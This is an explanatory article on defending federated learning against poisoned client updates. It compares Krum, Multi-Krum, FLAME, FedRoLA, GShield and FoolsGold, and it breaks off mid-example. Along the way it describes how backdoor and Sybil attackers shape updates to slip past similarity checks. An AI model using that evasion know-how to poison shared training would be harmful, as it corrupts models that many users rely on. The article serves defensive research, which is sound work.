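# Consistency-based and similarity-based detection of poisoned updates in federated learning

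## Federated learning, poisoned updates and what the server can compare

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server holds the model, and each client trains it on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016. Its uses include next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, models trained on the medical records of several hospitals, and fraud detection across banks (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

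Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check how a client produced its update. A client that wants to damage the model can send a harmful, or "poisoned", update, and the server has to judge it by comparing it with other updates. Consistency-based detection compares a client's update with that client's earlier ones, while similarity-based detection compares it with other clients' updates.

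### One training round

Training runs in rounds, often thousands of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends these clients the current global model $w_t$, the list of all the model's parameters in round $t$.
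3. Client $i$ trains on its own dataset $D_i$ and computes its update $g_i^t$.
4. The server combines the updates into a single vector $g^t$ by some formula, the aggregation rule.
5. The server moves the model: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha g^t$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

The letter $n$ stands for the number of clients. In the simplest case, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, use for their analysis, the update is a gradient:

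$$g_i^t = \nabla f(D_i, w_t)$$

Here $f(D_i, w_t)$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model $w_t$ does on client $i$'s data, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The minus sign in step 5 moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. Clients usually take several steps on small random batches of their data and send the accumulated result, so two honest runs from the same starting model can produce slightly different updates.

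The standard aggregation rule, federated averaging (FedAvg), weights each client's update by that client's share of the data: $g^t = \sum_i \frac{|D_i|}{|D|} g_i^t$, where $|D|$ is the total number of examples across all clients.

### How honest clients differ

A detector has to distinguish poisoned updates from honest ones that differ because clients hold different data. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) if every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client datasets are almost always non-IID, and Avent and colleagues give examples of how they differ. Photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos. Pictures of parked cars show snow in some parts of the United States and never in others. Two people who have typed the same words may want different next words, and one client may hold far more data than another. A single client's data can also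 change over time, with the seasons or with fashion.

Most of the experiments that Avent and colleagues surveyed split a standard dataset so that the simulated clients differed only in their mix of labels. An error rate measured "on non-IID data" may therefore cover only this kind of difference.

The set of clients can also change from round to round. With phones, a round typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices out of a population of a million or more, and Avent and colleagues expect a given phone to take part in training a model only once. Google's figures for Gboard, its Android keyboard, are slightly higher. According to Daly and colleagues (2026), the company's older system trained a Japanese language model for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each. Of the 35.5 million available devices, 8.5 million contributed, with an average of about 2.3 updates each. For an English model, a device could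 take part at most 8 times in 5,000 rounds, with at least 561 rounds between contributions. Federations of institutions, by contrast, have perhaps 2 to 100 members, and most members take part in every round.

### Poisoned updates

A client is honest if it runs the prescribed training program on its real data, and malicious otherwise. A malicious client may be a genuine device that an attacker has taken over or a fake one that the attacker has registered. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) allows for both and, like most of this literature, assumes that the server is trustworthy.

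In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, for example by swapping labels, and the client then trains as prescribed. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), still uses this division. Any data poisoning ends in a changed update, so Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of model poisoning, and probably a weaker one.

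The difference matters more for detection than that ranking suggests. Zhang and colleagues define a malicious client as one whose update is not the true gradient on its data, $g_i^t \neq \nabla f(D_i, w_t)$. But a client that trains faithfully on mislabelled data does send the true gradient on its data, and its updates can be as consistent from round to round as an honest client's.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird"; the finished model then classifies a green car as a bird whenever the mark is present. Researchers measure backdoor attacks by the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that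 the model classifies as the attacker wants. Accuracy on other inputs stays normal, so a server that monitors only overall accuracy won't detect the backdoor. In one experiment that Avent and colleagues cite, attackers who controlled 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) notes that some attackers also shape their updates to pass known defences, for instance by keeping the changes small.

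One attacker may run many clients at once, which security researchers call Sybils. Cao and colleagues point out that, outside federated learning, defenders usually find Sybils through internet addresses, network behaviour or social connections. A federated server may have none of this information, and it cannot look for copied datasets either.

### Two comparisons

The server may have a table of vectors, with a row for each client and a column for each round. It can compare one client's vectors across rounds or different clients' vectors within a round.

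Reading along the row means checking whether $g_i^t$ fits client $i$'s own past updates. If an honest client's data stays the same, its update changes between rounds mainly because the global model has moved, and the server can partly predict that change. FLDetector, by Zhang and colleagues, uses this idea. It requires honest clients to have stable data and a stable training procedure, and attackers to send updates that do not follow from any fixed dataset. The first condition fails when an honest user's habits change, and the second when an attacker trains faithfully on mislabelled data.

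Reading down the column means checking how $g_i^t$ relates to the updates of other clients, and for this the server needs a measure of nearness. Euclidean distance, $\lVert g_i^t - g_j^t \rVert$, is the straight-line distance between two updates and depends on both their length and their direction. Cosine similarity looks at direction alone:

$$\cos(g_i^t, g_j^t) = \frac{g_i^t \cdot g_j^t}{\lVert g_i^t \rVert \, \lVert g_j^t \rVert}$$

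Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for updates that point in the same direction to -1 for updates that point in opposite directions. An update multiplied by ten has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original but is far from it in Euclidean distance, so the choice of measure determines which kinds of tampering the server can detect.

After measuring how similar the updates are, the server must decide whether similarity is a good or bad sign. Many defences, such as Krum, an early example, treat the majority as the standard and suspect clients that differ from it. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying assumption that most clients are honest and that honest models cluster together. Honest models cluster less reliably when data is non-IID, and *GShield* (2025) criticises simple distance-based checks on these grounds, since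 they work best when honest clients behave alike. Other defences suspect clients that are too similar. FoolsGold, as *FedFG* (2026) describes it, reduces the weight of clients whose gradients are highly similar across rounds, on the assumption that they are colluding. Variety among honest clients helps this approach because it makes the similarity among Sybils easier to detect.

These readings can contradict each other. Suppose that 30 of 100 clients send nearly identical updates and the other 70 send widely scattered ones. A server that trusts the largest tight cluster will accept the 30 updates, while a server that looks for collusion will flag them as suspicious. The updates alone aren't enough to tell which server is right, because that depends on how similar honest clients are in the particular application.

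### What secure aggregation hides

Both comparisons require the server to read each client's update, but many systems deliberately hide individual updates because they can reveal a good deal about the client's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. That parameter's entry in the update is non-zero only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list words the user typed.

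Their remedy, secure aggregation, lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. For example, suppose three clients have the values 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first and second clients share the mask 50, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 30. The first client sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74. The second sends 7 - 50 + 30 = -13, which wraps to 87, and the third sends 2 - 20 - 30 = -48, which wraps to 52. Each number on its own looks random. Their total is 213, which wraps to 13, the sum of the original values. The full protocol does this for vectors with millions of entries and still works if up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

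With secure aggregation, the server sees only one total per round, so it cannot compare individual updates. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has used the technique in production for Gboard language models and for text selection on Android, with thousands of clients in a round. Robust alternatives to the average, such as the median, are difficult to use with secure aggregation because it computes only sums. Avent and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2019, although they knew of a way to approximate one kind of median with several secure sums. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean and similar rules are compatible with existing protocols.

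Some defences try to do without individual updates. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) proposes one in which clients report the aggregated model's loss on their own data, and the server uses these losses to adjust the clients' reputations. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions two more. PEAR computes similarity signals on encrypted updates, and FedGT borrows from group testing, which tests pooled samples to find the few bad ones. All three defences work with less information than they would have if the server could read every update.

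In Google's newer system, devices upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and training runs on the server side, inside secure hardware that hides the data even from the operator. A client therefore has no update to tamper with, though it can still upload bad data. A per-client check could in principle run inside the secure hardware, where the training program handles each device's data unencrypted, though this may not remain possible. For analytics, a simpler task than training, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a protocol that hides individual contributions even from the secure hardware.

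Checking a client's update against its past updates also requires the server to recognize the same client over time. It can do this with hospitals and banks, which are known by name. In the phone setting that Avent and colleagues describe, the server uses no client identifiers, so it can't link a client's updates across rounds even if it can read every update. Comparing updates within one round doesn't require identifying clients.

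### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it misses. An operator most needs to know the chance that a flagged client is malicious, which depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, the share of all clients that are malicious.

Take 1,000 clients of whom 20 are malicious, and a detector with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. It catches 18 of the 20 attackers. It also flags 5% of the 980 honest clients, which is 49. Of the 67 flagged clients, only 27% are malicious. The same detector looks far better when attackers are common:

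| Malicious clients out of 1,000 | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

A detector can therefore seem reliable in an experiment with 20% malicious clients, even though most of the clients it would flag in a deployment with 2% would be honest. For half of the flags to be correct at 2%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

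Repeated checks make false flags more likely. An honest client checked in ten rounds would have a 40% chance of being flagged at least once if the detector's mistakes were independent. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, because the same unusual clients will tend to look suspicious each time. Avent and colleagues worry about this long tail of users, whose updates lie far from the median for innocent reasons. Removing these users makes the model worse for people like them.

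### Removing clients or limiting their influence

Dou and colleagues divide defences into those that detect and remove malicious clients and those that keep every client but limit the harm any one can do. The second approach, robust aggregation, replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one parameter. Their average is 10.84, and the last client could have moved it to any value by sending a different number. The median is 1.1. The trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is also 1.1. Both rules treat each parameter separately, and neither identifies which clients are malicious.

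The approaches overlap, since a server can respond to a suspicious comparison by removing the client or, as with FoolsGold, by giving it less weight. An honest client loses all its influence if the server removes it, but may lose only part if the server reduces its weight.

Robust rules hold up only against a limited number of attackers. If three of five values are poisoned, the median is itself a poisoned value. Dou and colleagues add that malicious clients who stay in the system keep some influence, but they also find that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine detection with robust aggregation. Their server removes flagged clients, restarts training with the rest, and relies on a robust rule to contain the few attackers it missed. It restarts training because it must collect enough updates to flag clients confidently, and by then, as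 Cao and colleagues observe, the attackers have often already poisoned the model.

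## Flagging updates that differ from the majority

Most similarity-based detectors assume that honest updates cluster. Honest clients start each round from the same model and all try to improve it, so their updates should point in roughly the same direction. An attacker who wants to push the model in another direction has to send a different update, which the server can look for among the outliers. To do this, the server needs no record of past updates and no data of its own.

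### Krum and Multi-Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proposed Krum, the best-known rule of this kind. A "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction. The paper first proves that a single malicious client can force a weighted average to any value. Choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others works against one attacker but can fail against two who cooperate, because a very distant update still counts in every client's total and pulls the centre towards itself.

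Krum therefore ignores each update's most distant peers. The server assumes that $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and gives each client the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ clients whose updates lie nearest to $g_i$. It then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

An honest client has $n-f-1$ honest peers, enough to fill its list without any attackers. A malicious client has at most $f-1$ accomplices, so if $n > 2f+2$ its list must include at least two honest clients. Attackers far from everyone else will therefore score badly even if their updates are close together.

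Under that condition, Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update Krum selects points, on average, in broadly the same direction as the true gradient. The proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from a single distribution centred on that gradient, which is reasonable if every client samples the same data. It also limits how much the honest updates can vary. With six clients and one assumed attacker, their standard deviation must be below about 24% of the gradient's length. Gradients shrink towards the end of training, so the guarantee eventually stops applying even when clients are similar.

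Using only one update wastes the work of all the other honest clients, so Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. If the server sets $m = n-f$, it drops $f$ clients in every round, the number it assumes are malicious, regardless of how many actually are. If it assumes 20 of 100 clients are attackers when only 2 are, it excludes at least 18 honest clients in every round, and at most a tenth of its flags can be correct.

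### An honest client with rare data

In a small example with one unusual but honest client, six clients each send a single number. The server assumes one attacker, so each score is the sum of three squared distances.

| Update | Client | Three nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | honest | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | honest | 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | honest | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.06 |
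| 1.2 | honest | 1.1, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | honest, with rare data | 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 | 4.86 |
| 1.4 | malicious | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.29 |

Multi-Krum drops the client with the worst score, which is the honest one with rare data, and keeps the attacker. The five remaining updates average 1.12, while the honest clients' average is 1.34. A plain average of all six updates, including the attacker's, is 1.35, so here filtering gives a less accurate result than not filtering.

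The outcome depends on how extreme a value the attacker sends. If the malicious client had sent 50, the plain average would have been 9.45, while Multi-Krum would have dropped the 50, kept the 2.5 and returned exactly 1.34. Multi-Krum is good at removing extreme updates, but it has trouble when a malicious update is closer to the majority than the most unusual honest update is. These small deviations can build up over many rounds.

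The example also falls outside Krum's guarantee, because the honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.59, or 44% of their average, and the limit is 24%.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its introduction. They measure a rule $F$ by its robustness coefficient:

$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup \frac{\lVert F(g_1, \ldots, g_n) - \bar{g}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert g_i - \bar{g}_S \rVert^2}$$

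$S$ is any group of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, and $\bar{g}_S$ is the average of their updates. The numerator is the rule's squared error, and the denominator is the variance of the honest clients' updates. The supremum is the worst case over all updates and all choices of $S$, so a coefficient of 2 means the squared error can be up to twice the honest variance.

For 100 clients and 20 attackers, their bounds put Multi-Krum's coefficient between 1.3 and 4.4 and Krum's between 1.6 and 7.8. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had earlier given an upper bound of 8 for Krum. No rule can have a coefficient below 0.33. The guarantees are relative to the variance among honest clients' updates, so the permitted error grows as clients' data diverges.

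Bareilles and colleagues obtained the lower bound for Multi-Krum from a case much like the example above. Of the ten clients, six are honest with updates at 0, two are honest with updates at -1, and two are malicious with updates at 0.99. The malicious updates are slightly nearer the centre than the honest ones at -1, so Multi-Krum drops the two honest clients at -1. The honest average is -0.25, but Multi-Krum returns about +0.25, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

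### Clustering by direction

Krum's Euclidean distances depend on both the length and the direction of an update. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, handle the two separately. Their defence, which targets backdoors, works in three stages:

1. The server computes the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of clients' models. It passes these distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves isolated points out. The smallest permitted cluster is $n/2+1$ clients, so there can be only one. The server rejects every client outside it.
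2. The server measures how far each client's model has moved from the last global model and takes the median of these lengths. It shortens any longer update to the median.
3. The server averages the admitted models and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that remains.

The clustering in stage 1 catches changes of direction, and stage 2 handles scaling. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls both the angle and the length can make a poisoned model arbitrarily hard to detect. They therefore use clustering only to remove the models likely to do the most harm, which also reduces the noise they have to add.

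Some earlier defences always split the updates into two groups and rejected the smaller one, so they excluded honest clients even when there were no attackers. FLAME avoids this because its single cluster can expand to include every client. But it can still exclude a large honest minority. If 60 of 100 clients write in one language and 40 in another, and their updates form two distinct groups, the server can admit the 60 and reject all 40.

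*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) keeps the majority rule, requiring the accepted cluster to hold at least half of the clients. It first compresses the parameters into fewer dimensions, because measures such as cosine similarity become less reliable for vectors with very many entries.

### Comparing one layer at a time

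A single similarity score for a whole neural network can hide a large change in one of its layers. In *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) looked for the most revealing layer to compare. They had ten clients separately train a four-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which they divided unevenly among the clients. The clients' networks differed most in the last layer. The clients' data differed mainly in the mix of labels, and the last layer turns the network's internal features into labels.

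CosDefense compares the last layer of each client's update with the last layer of the current global model and flags clients whose cosine similarity is much *higher* than average. In the reported tests, malicious updates aligned with the model's existing weights, while honest updates moved the model in other directions.

If the last layer reflects a client's labels better than any other layer, using it to detect poisoned updates will also make honest clients with unusual labels stand out the most.

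Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation*, use voting to reduce the dependence on any one layer. Their method, FedRoLA, computes a similarity index for each client in each layer and flags clients with unusually high values. It ignores any layer in which it flags half of the clients or more. The server then looks for clients flagged in every remaining layer. If there are none, it lowers the required number of layers by one and looks again. A client flagged in only one layer is therefore not rejected as long as another client is flagged in more layers.

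### Failures with no attacker present

A detector that favours the majority can harm the model even when every client is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives three examples.

In the simplest example, each of an odd number of clients sends either +1 or -1 with equal probability, so the expected value is 0. Krum and the median both return one of the submitted values, so the result is always +1 or -1, and adding more clients doesn't reduce the error.

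The second example is an experiment with an unbalanced version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, so the two most common made up about 75% of the data. The researchers shuffled the images, divided them equally among 16 clients, and had each client compute its update from one image at a time. Gradients from images of the same digit are much closer together than gradients from different digits, so most updates in each round formed tight groups around the common digits. Krum, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) kept choosing from those groups. Their models reached only about 75% accuracy because they had learnt only the two most common digits.

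The third example has a single peak but a long tail on one side. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26, so an estimate based on the middle value always underestimates the mean. This may be the most worrying case for language models, since word frequencies also have long tails.

None of these cases requires clients with different data. In the MNIST experiment, every client had a random share of the same images, and the problem came from computing each update on a single image. Larger batches would have made the updates more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that Krum and the median may be adequate for standard image tasks with large batches.

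That remedy fails when clients hold different data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, gave different digits to different clients. A client that has only sevens sends an update computed only from sevens, whatever the batch size. They ran one test on unbalanced data with 20 honest clients, and another on balanced data in which 5 of 25 clients were malicious and copied an honest client's update. The table gives the final models' accuracy.

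| Aggregation rule | No attackers, unbalanced data | Five copying clients, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The plain average beat all three rules that use the middle of the updates, both with and without attackers. The attackers sent copies of one honest client's updates, so a check for outliers found nothing wrong with them, and the copies made that client's data look far more typical than it was.

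Centred clipping did almost as well as the plain average in both tests. It keeps every client but shortens updates that lie more than a chosen distance from a starting estimate. In the six-client example, with a starting estimate of 1.1 and a maximum distance of 0.5, it returns 1.2. The client with rare data loses only some of its influence.

### How many honest clients are lost

Yan and colleagues measured how often each detector flags the wrong client, which final accuracy doesn't show. They simulated 128 clients with non-IID data, 32 of them malicious, and drew 32 clients at random for each round. They tried five attacks on each defence, and the table covers the one that reduced that defence's accuracy most. Each cell gives the false positive rate, followed by the share of attackers caught.

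| Dataset | Multi-Krum | CosDefense | FedRoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 43% / 44% | 85% / 50% | 3% / 97% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 54% / 24% | 87% / 50% | 5% / 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 43% / 41% | 87% / 52% | 3% / 96% |
| Shakespeare (next character) | 43% / 40% | 80% / 51% | 3% / 93% |
| HARBox (phone motion sensors) | 37% / 46% | 81% / 52% | 5% / 92% |

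On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum excluded honest and malicious clients at almost the same rate, so it did no better than excluding clients at random. It did worse on CIFAR-100. CosDefense was more likely to flag an honest client than a malicious one on all five datasets.

Some of Multi-Krum's errors came from dropping too many clients. The CIFAR-10 rates imply that it excluded about 14 of the 32 clients per round, though only about 8 would have been malicious. Even with a perfect ranking, it would have excluded about 6 honest clients, roughly a quarter of the honest ones. Dropping fewer clients would have reduced the false positives, but the attackers would still have ranked no worse than the honest clients.

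FedRoLA's figures are far better, and they show that non-IID data need not cause a high false positive rate. However, they come from the method's own designers. The designers also tested FedRoLA against an attack built to stay within the normal range of similarity. The share of attackers caught then fell from 97% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 52% on CIFAR-100, while the false positive rate barely changed. It is unclear how much analysing each layer separately helps. When the researchers treated the whole network as one layer, the better of FedRoLA's two versions lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but about two points under most attacks on the motion-sensor data.

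Overall accuracy can understate the harm of rejecting honest clients. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum rejected more than two-fifths of them, yet its model's accuracy under its worst attack was only about four points below FedRoLA's (56.2% versus 60.4%). Much of the rejected clients' data probably resembled data that other clients supplied. In the MNIST experiments, however, excluding the only client with examples of a class meant that the model never learned that class, a loss that the false positive rate counts the same as any other rejection of an honest client.

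### Mixing updates before comparing them

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into random groups of $s$, averages each group, and runs Krum or another robust rule on the averages. Each average combines several clients' updates, so the averages resemble one another more than individual updates do. The expected squared distance between the averages of two honest buckets is at most $1/s$ of the bound for the updates of two honest clients.

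The example with +1 and -1 shows why this helps. If the server pairs the clients at random, about half of the pairs average 0, a quarter average +1 and a quarter average -1. With enough clients, both Krum and the median now return 0, the correct answer.

However, one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and buckets of two, up to 10 of the 50 buckets are bad, so the malicious share can rise from 10% to 20%. With buckets of four, it can reach 40%. The proof for Krum with bucketing holds only when this share is below 25%, and the proof for the median only when it is below 50%, so a server that expects many attackers can use only small buckets. Bucketing also makes it harder to identify attackers, because any client in a bucket could have caused a suspicious average.

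For a single rare client, the benefit is modest. Averaged over the 15 ways to pair the six clients in the earlier example, the median of the three bucket averages is 1.20, compared with 1.15 for the median of the original updates and 1.34 for the true honest average. The bucket containing the 2.5 always has the highest average, so it is never the median.

*Fixing by Mixing* argues that random buckets reduce the differences between clients only on average, with no guarantee for the worst case. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. This gives a firmer guarantee against attackers but does little for rare clients. If each of the six clients' updates is averaged with its four nearest neighbours, the rare client's 2.5 becomes 1.44, while the others all become 1.12 because their averages don't include the rare client's update.

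### Learning what honest similarity looks like

A server could also find out how much honest clients normally differ before it starts judging them. *GShield* does this in an initial period of 5 to 15 "safe rounds", in which it assumes that no client is malicious. In each one, the server computes cosine similarities between the last layers of the updates and splits the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as normal and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its similarity scores. In later rounds it accepts a client with score $\text{sim}_i$ only if

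$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \leq z$$

where $z$ is a chosen threshold. Unlike Multi-Krum, this rule has no fixed number of clients to exclude, and in a round without attackers it could accept everyone.

The tests used 50 clients with non-IID data, half of them in each round. Malicious clients relabelled examples of one class as another, and recall was the share of the relabelled class that the final model still classified correctly. *GShield*'s largest gains were on CIC-Darknet2020, a dataset of network traffic. With 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds, recall was 77% with *GShield* and below 1% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST with the same settings, recall was 92% with *GShield*, 81% with Krum and 85% with FLAME. With 15 safe rounds, *GShield* and FLAME both reached about 94%.

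These results show better protection for the class under attack. They don't show whether honest clients with rare data fare any better, because the paper reports recall and a combined accuracy score for the model but no false positive rates. The design gives some reason to doubt that they do. The method assumes every client in a safe round is honest, yet the server still splits them into two clusters and leaves the smaller one out of both the model and the profile. The paper calls the excluded updates outliers or low-quality, but they could easily include one from a hospital with unusual patients. The profile then describes only the dominant group, and its standard deviation is probably too small for honest clients as a whole. Even within that group, a threshold of $z = 2$ would reject about 5% of clients in each round if the scores followed a normal distribution.

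The safe rounds are also a strong assumption. It can be justified in a federation that begins with a few known hospitals and admits others later, but it is much harder to justify in an open system, where an attacker may be present from the first round.

### When the server draws only a few clients

Krum, FLAME and FedRoLA all need honest clients to outnumber attackers. So does centred clipping, and the proof that Karimireddy and colleagues give for it covers a malicious share of at most 10%. The honest majority has to exist among the clients in the current round, not just in the pool as a whole. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, examine how often chance alone can break this condition. If a share $q$ of a large pool is malicious and the server draws $k$ clients at random, the probability of drawing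 exactly $i$ attackers is approximately

$$P(i) = \binom{k}{i} q^i (1-q)^{k-i}$$

Suppose that 20% of the client pool is malicious and the server draws 10 clients each round. The probability that at least half of those drawn are malicious is about 3.3%, or roughly one round in thirty. If rounds are independent, the probability that this happens at least once in $W$ rounds is $1 - (1 - 0.033)^W$, which is about 96% for 100 rounds.

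Krum needs a larger margin, with at least $2f+3$ clients in a round that contains $f$ attackers. Ten clients can therefore include no more than three attackers. The same formula gives these probabilities for a pool that is 20% malicious:

| Clients drawn | Attackers fill half the places or more | At least once in 100 rounds | Krum's condition fails | At least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
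| 10 | 3.3% | 96% | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 23% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 0.09% | 9% |

The risk falls quickly as rounds get larger. With thousands of phones in each round, as in Google's keyboard training, a 20% minority would essentially never become a majority by chance. Small rounds are more common in research simulations and in networks with unreliable connections, such as the satellite systems that Maric and Abbas consider.

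Sampling may also explain some published failures. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 10 of 100 clients per round and found that Krum withstood attacks until 30% of the clients were malicious, then failed. At that level, about 35% of random draws would include four or more attackers, which is too many for Krum's guarantee to hold with ten clients.

A broken condition doesn't always damage the model. Maric and Abbas stress that the outcome also depends on the attack, the honest updates and the state of the model, and one bad round may do little lasting harm. But their basic calculation assumes that attackers take part no more often than anyone else. If malicious clients make up 20% of the pool but are twice as likely to participate, they will fill a third of the places on average. In a round of ten clients, they would hold at least half the places 21% of the time.

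Maric and Abbas recommend that the server set a minimum number of clients for each round, based on the expected number of attackers, and postpone the update if fewer take part. For Krum with three expected attackers, the minimum would be nine. But the expected number is an average, and some rounds will have more attackers, so the server has to wait for considerably more clients to have enough in nearly every round.

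## Flagging updates that are too similar to each other

A server can also flag updates that are unusually similar to each other. Honest clients' updates vary with their data, while an attacker who runs many clients for one purpose tends to send nearly the same update from all of them. Sending more copies can defeat Krum and FLAME, but it only makes the attack easier to detect by similarity.

A small experiment in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed that a second Sybil can make an attack much more effective. Ten honest clients each held the MNIST images of one digit, and the attacker's clients held 1s labelled as 7s. With one malicious client, the final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96.2%, because the Sybils outnumbered the only honest client with correctly labelled 1s. Accuracy on the other digits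 fell by only 1.4 points.

### How FoolsGold works

Their defence, FoolsGold, gives each client a learning rate between 0 and 1, which acts as the client's weight in that round. The same researchers describe the full method in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*:

1. The server adds up each client's updates so far, $H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_i^t$. Training on random batches makes single updates erratic, and adding them cancels some of the noise.
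2. It picks out the features that matter, which are the output-layer parameters with large values in the global model. Sybils then can't disguise themselves by varying parameters that hardly affect the predictions.
3. It computes $c_{ij}$, the cosine similarity between $H_i$ and $H_j$ on those features. An attacker can easily change an update's length, but changing its direction makes the attack less effective.
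4. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$.
5. It corrects for honest clients that resemble an attacker, a step the paper calls pardoning. Wherever $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i / v_j$. A Sybil usually resembles another Sybil more than it resembles any honest client, so the correction helps the honest client and not the Sybil.
6. It sets $a_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, using the corrected similarities, and divides every $a_i$ by the largest one. At least one client therefore keeps its full weight.
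7. It replaces $a_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right)$ and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With the usual setting $\kappa = 1$, a value below about 0.38 becomes 0 and a value above about 0.62 becomes 1. Without this step, many Sybils with small weights could still add up to a large influence.

FoolsGold is a similarity-based method. It stores the sum of each client's updates as a history, but uses it only to compare clients with each other, not to check whether a client's new update fits that client's own past. A client whose updates changed wildly from round to round would pass as long as their sum didn't resemble any other client's. Most of the published tests ran without the history and compared updates from a single round.

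### An example with two Sybils

Suppose clients A, B and C are honest, and S1 and S2 are Sybils. C holds many examples of the class under attack, so its update history partly resembles those of S1 and S2.

| | A | B | C | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| S1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | – | 0.98 |
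| S2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 | – |

FoolsGold turns these similarities into weights as follows:

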